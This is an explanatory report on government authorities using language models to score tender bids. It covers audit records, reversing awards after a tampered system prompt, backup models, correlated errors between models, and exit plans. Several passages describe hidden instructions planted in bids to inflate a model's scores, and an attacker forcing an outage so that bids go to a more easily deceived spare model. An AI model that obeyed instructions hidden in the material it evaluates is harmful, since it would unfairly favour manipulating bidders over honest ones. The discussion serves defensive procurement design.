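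Missing records could decide bid protests even if nobody can show that the AI made a mistake. US procurement rules require a documented, independent judgement, and PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* predicts that the first successful AI protest will succeed because an agency failed to document its decision. SmallGovCon's *GAO Sustains Protest Due to Agency's Inadequate Documentation and Unequal Evaluation* (2026) reports that the GAO upheld a protest that didn't involve AI in 2026, partly because the Defense Intelligence Agency had documented its evaluation inadequately. Saving the AI's prompts and answers therefore protects the authority as well as the bidders.

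### Undoing a bad award

Suppose an auditor discovers the edited system prompt that was live for 21 working days and covered 84 awards worth €168 million. The authority should first stop signing contracts that depend on that prompt. But freezing payments on all 84 awards for a month would hold back €14 million if the treasury pays each contract over a year. Most of that money would be owed to companies that won honestly, and some small builders would be unable to pay their staff.

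The 84 tenders contain about 420 bids, and rescoring each one 20 times with the approved prompt costs about $840 at 10 US cents a run. These repeated runs quickly separate the ten awards that the edit changed from close results that might have gone either way by chance. The treasury can then hold payments on those ten and release the rest.

Rerunning the evaluations works here because the model is sound. If the fault were in the model's weights, a rerun would repeat it, and the authority would need a clean model or human evaluators. One official taking a week per tender would need about 20 months to redo all 84.

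The remedy for each of the ten contracts depends on how far it has progressed. Before signature, the authority can correct the ranking. After signature, the company has rights under the contract, and cancelling may cost more than it saves. In the boiler tender with the edited certificate rule, Company C won at €2.15 million although B had offered €2 million, a difference of €3,750 for each of the 40 schools. If C has finished ten schools, giving the other 30 to B saves €112,500. If C has already bought the remaining boilers and can claim €200,000 for them, the authority loses money by cancelling, and 30 schools may start the winter without heating. The authority might do better to let C finish and compensate B.

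If C took part in the fraud, the authority may have grounds to cancel the contract without compensation and recover its losses. It can prepare for this by stating in every contract that tampering with the evaluation ends the company's right to further payment. This clause would be harder to use against a company that benefited from an edit it knew nothing about.

Courts may also leave a flawed award in place. In July 2025 the Court of Federal Claims found that the US Navy had made irrational errors in awarding a contract for maritime surveillance in Egypt, and that the errors had harmed the losing bidder. It still refused to block the contract, on national security grounds, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

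Benefit decisions are legally easier to reverse, since an authority can pay arrears to a wrongly refused family. But the family may already have missed its rent, and a general freeze would harm everyone whose claim was sound. The safer emergency rule is to keep paying existing claimants, suspend new automated refusals and have officials decide the urgent cases first.

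## Second suppliers, self-hosted models and exit plans

Officials can decide urgent cases by hand for a while, but the authority will eventually need a working model again, and an emergency is a bad time to choose one. The authority could rent a second model in advance, run an open-weight model on its own computers, or use a model built in its own country. Each option changes who can alter the system or switch it off.

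### Who controls each arrangement

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives governments a framework for choosing between these options. Some of the researchers led publicly funded model projects in Singapore and Switzerland, so they know the practical problems but may also be sympathetic to building. The table applies the main options to the invented authority, which pays 10 US cents to score each of its 5,000 bids a year.

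| Arrangement | Who can alter the model | Who can switch it off | Who must secure the weights | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rented model | The supplier | The supplier, its cloud company or its government | The supplier and its cloud company | $500 a year |
| Two rented models that both score every bid | Each supplier, but only its own model | Either supplier can stop one; a shared cloud company or government can stop both | Both suppliers | $1,000 a year, plus a second round of testing |
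| Self-hosted open-weight model | The developer before the download, the authority's administrators afterwards | The authority's administrators | The authority | About $140,000 a year for computers, plus staff |
| Nationally built model | The institute that trains it, and anyone who can give the institute orders | The institute or its government | The institute | Perhaps $14–48 million of computing to train it, plus staff, data and running costs |

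Renting from two American companies protects the authority if one of them has an outage or a contract dispute, but it would not help much if the US government gave both companies an order like the one in June 2026.

Once an authority has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't take back the file, but the authority's own administrators can alter the weights as well as the system prompt.

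A national model removes the foreign supplier but gives the country's own government more control. If an agency like AKSHI trained the model and ran the tender system, the same few people could alter the weights, the prompt and the logs. Neither Singapore nor Switzerland requires its public bodies to use the national model for everything.

### Checking the cost figures

Lu and colleagues point out that rental costs grow with use, so a heavy user may eventually pay less by running its own system. The invented authority scores far too few bids to reach that point. Suppose its open-weight model needs eight GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, at $2 an hour each. Running them all year costs about $140,000, and the authority would have to score 1.4 million bids a year before renting cost as much. It could hire the GPUs for only 200 hours a year, for $3,200, but a cloud company would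 then hold the weights and could switch the server off.

Saving money is therefore a poor reason for this authority to host a model, but hosting is fairly cheap as insurance. Even with another $400,000 for staff, it would cost less than 0.03% of the €2 billion the authority awards each year.

The $2 price comes from the framework's list of published training costs. The list gives $5.6 million for DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, and about $2.75 million for Olmo 3.1, a smaller American one. Both figures work out at $2 per GPU hour. They are easy to misread because, as Lu and colleagues warn, such figures often cover only the final training run. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that all the computing for a new model costs 1.2 to 4 times as much as that run. DeepSeek V3 would then have cost between $6.7 million and $22 million, before salaries and data. Yet Lu and colleagues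 later use the $5.6 million figure as evidence that training costs may fall rapidly.

Switzerland's Apertus, which has 70 billion weights, took about 6 million GPU hours to train. At $2 an hour, that is $12 million for the final run, or $14 million to $48 million with the experiments. Another of the framework's rough guides to the budget is the market value of companies that have built comparable models. For leading developers, that is many billions of dollars, though it covers much more than one model. A finance ministry could use the framework to defend a budget of $10 million or $1 billion.

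Adapting an open-weight model takes far less computing than training one from scratch. Singapore's SEA-LION project trained its first small models from scratch, then switched to giving open models further training in South-East Asian languages. The further training for one version with 70 billion weights took about 76,000 GPU hours, or roughly $150,000 at the same price per GPU hour. Albania might get a model that reads Albanian well this way, with about an eightieth of the computing that Apertus needed. Commercial developers often replace their models within a year, so a government would have to repeat at least some of the work to keep up.

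### Why a second model is not an independent check

A second model can catch the first one's errors only if it makes different ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. An authority that rents the two best models may therefore get two that fail on the same bids.

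The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, a task closer to scoring bids. They then simulated employers hiring for the same job, each interviewing the quarter of applicants its model rated highest. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with only 0.3% if each employer had chosen independently at random. Not all of the difference is shared error, because some of those applicants were presumably weak and good evaluators should agree about them.

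Later studies have found similar problems in other kinds of work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the models' errors into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation)

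The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Two models with the same correlation would be equivalent to 1.4. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. An official who scores a bid without seeing the model's answer may therefore add more independent information than a second model would, even though human scores are imprecise.

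Adding more models may help less than their pairwise correlations suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same mathematics problems. Every model failed the same 5.2% of them, more than twice the share that the pairwise correlations predicted. This result rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that all models get some questions wrong for the same reason.

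Choosing a model from a different developer doesn't solve the problem either. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) compared 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, using simple detectors trained to read from each model's internal activity whether it classified a statement as true. Two models from the same family both classified a false statement as true 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another type of detector, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs.

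*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that a committee of different models can resist hidden instructions better than one model, but concludes that full independence is unattainable because models learn from overlapping text. A second model therefore offers some protection, but much less than two independent checks would.

### The common-cause calculation

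Safety engineers have a simple formula for backup equipment that shares a weakness with the main equipment, such as two pumps on one power supply. It also works for two models that read the same manipulated bid:

chance that both are fooled = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here p is the chance that the bid fools any one model, and β is the share of that risk that comes from a common cause, such as similar training text. The first part covers cases where the bid fools both models for the same reason, and the second covers cases where it happens to fool them for separate reasons.

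Suppose p is 5% and β is 60%. The first part is 0.6 × 5% = 3% and the second is (0.4 × 5%)² = 0.04%, so the bid fools both models about 3% of the time. Out of 100 manipulated bids, about five would fool the first model, and the second would catch only two of those. If the models were independent, a bid would fool both 5% × 5% = 0.25% of the time.

The 60% value for β is an assumption, since nobody has measured β for manipulated bids. Kim and colleagues also report a figure of 60%, but they measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Both models would be fooled 1.6% of the time if β were 30%, and 4.5% of the time if it were 90%.

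Gorbett and colleagues use a related formula that starts from a measured correlation, ρ, and allows the two models to have different error rates:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The measured correlations averaged 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. If both error rates are 5%, those correlations give joint failure rates of 2.0% and 1.5%, which correspond to β values of about 37% and 27%. The assumed 60% therefore looks high for ordinary mistakes.

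A β of 60% may be more realistic for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can look for wording that fools both models. At that value, a bid that fools one model also fools the other 61% of the time. This is within the range found in the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, where hidden instructions that worked on the most resistant model also worked on each of the others 44% to 81% of the time. Open-weight models were generally easier to deceive.

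The formula also helps an authority decide what to spend money on. Starting from a joint risk of 3%, halving β reduces it to 1.6%, and halving p reduces it to 1.5%. Better defences on both models therefore reduce the joint risk about as much as a much less similar second model would, and are probably easier to obtain.

### A second vote or a spare

The authority can have the second model score every bid or keep it ready for an outage. These uses call for different models.

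Suppose two models score every bid in the boiler tender and the authority averages the results. Company A deserves 70 for quality, but its wording adds three points in one model. The average is 71.5, which gives A a total of 88.6, and Company B still wins with 89. If the wording adds three points in both models, the average is 73 and A wins with 89.2. A also wins if the wording adds six points in one model and none in the other. The authority should therefore send bids with large disagreements to an official instead of averaging the scores. Because scores can vary by three points between runs, it should compare each model's average over several runs.

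The authority can also find some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues give each model a statement and its opposite, only one of which is true. In a tender, these might be "A's guarantee is longer than B's" and "A's guarantee is not longer than B's". A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, and if both models do this, they share an error. But the test misses wrong answers that don't contradict each other, and a successful hidden instruction would probably produce these by making the model favour A every time.

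Using two models for every bid has other drawbacks. Both suppliers can read the bids, and the authority has two sets of keys to protect. The work is also easier to halt. If each model is unavailable 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, requiring both scores stops the work about 2% of the time. Allowing either model to do the work alone reduces this to 0.01%.

A spare model doesn't catch false scores while the main model is in use, because it isn't scoring bids then. It should score bids much as the main model does, so that companies get similar treatment before and after a switch. A model that checks every bid, by contrast, is more useful if it makes different mistakes from the main model. The spare should also come from another supplier, run on another cloud and, if possible, be beyond the reach of any government that has power over the main model. A self-hosted open-weight model meets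 these conditions well.

But if the spare model is easier to deceive, an attacker could cause an outage and then submit a bid with hidden instructions. The authority can guard against this by having officials score all free text while the spare is in use. It should also require approval from two organisations before anybody switches models, because a corrupt insider might want to use the weaker one.

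### An exit plan

An exit plan sets out how the authority will keep working if it loses its model or decides to leave the supplier. The authority should start by keeping its prompts, original bids, scores and test cases in common file formats that another system can use, on computers the supplier doesn't control. It should also keep the training examples for any specially trained version of the model.

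The authority should test the replacement before depending on it. Replaying 780 old cases at 10 cents each costs $78, so the authority could do this every three months and after every change to either model. It should check which bids pass as well as how they rank. If the rules exclude any bid that scores below 60 for quality, a slightly stricter model could exclude several good companies even if it ranked all the bids in the same order.

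Tender documents should name the replacement model, and the authority should publish a hash of its prompt along with a hash of the main model's prompt. If the main model fails halfway through a tender, the replacement should score every bid, including those already scored. Otherwise Company A might be scored by a more generous model than Company B.

The authority also needs a procedure that uses no model. If an official takes an hour to score a bid for quality, the usual 20 bids a day take 20 hours, so three trained officials could keep up, even during a suspension as long as the one in June. They would still rely on the register checks and the software that calculates totals. Evaluating every tender in full, at 40 hours each, would require 20 officials.

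These officials must still know how to do the work. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, warn that staff who rely on a model may lose their analytical skills, and advise institutions to stay able to work without it. The authority could rotate its officials through the random audits, in which they would evaluate whole tenders without the model.

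Notice periods in the contract should be longer than the time a switch takes. Sixty days is enough only if the authority has already done most of the testing, legal review and training. A government order may allow no notice.

A rehearsal shows whether an exit plan works. Once a year, without warning the staff, the authority could disconnect a test copy of its system from the supplier and give it 20 bids from finished tenders, so that a failure would harm no company. It would measure how long the staff took to produce the first valid score and note what else stopped working. It might find that the replacement's access key had expired, or that a program for checking certificates had also been sending its text to the same supplier.

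### What American procurement rules cover

American rules on buying AI cover parts of such a plan. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, tells federal agencies to pay attention to data portability and long-term interoperability to avoid costly dependence on a supplier. JD Supra, which publishes law firms' articles, reports that the memo recommends tender terms on knowledge transfer, portable data and models, licensing, and clear prices. A supplier that guards its weights closely is unlikely to agree to make its model portable.

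The General Services Administration's (GSA) *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause for AI contracts released in March, proposed more specific terms, several of which would make it easier to leave a supplier. It required "open and standard" data formats and APIs, and reports of incidents within one to 72 hours, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, by the law firm Wiley. By comparison, OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Contractors also had to give 30 days' written notice before adding or materially changing a service provider, according to Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm.

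Companies objected strongly, and the agency published a heavily revised version in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the new clause as governing how contractors safeguard data in language models. Its duties extend to developers, operators and integrators that have no direct contract with the government, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026). This wider coverage would help an agency that buys its software from a small firm and never deals with the company behind the model. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, the date of *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers.

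None of these provisions requires an agency to test a replacement, keep officials who can do the work by hand, or rehearse a switch. Portable data lets an agency take its records to another supplier, but another model may score bids differently. The March draft set 30 days' notice for changes of service provider, but the Pentagon needed about seven months to remove Claude. The same draft prohibited AI systems or components from non-US entities, which would have ruled out a Chinese or French open-weight model as a backup.

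Albania's procurement law does not specify how authorities should buy or monitor AI systems. Better contract terms would fill only some of these gaps, because testing, staffing and rehearsal are the authority's duties, not the supplier's. A law would have to impose these duties, and an audit office would have to check that the authority had carried them out.
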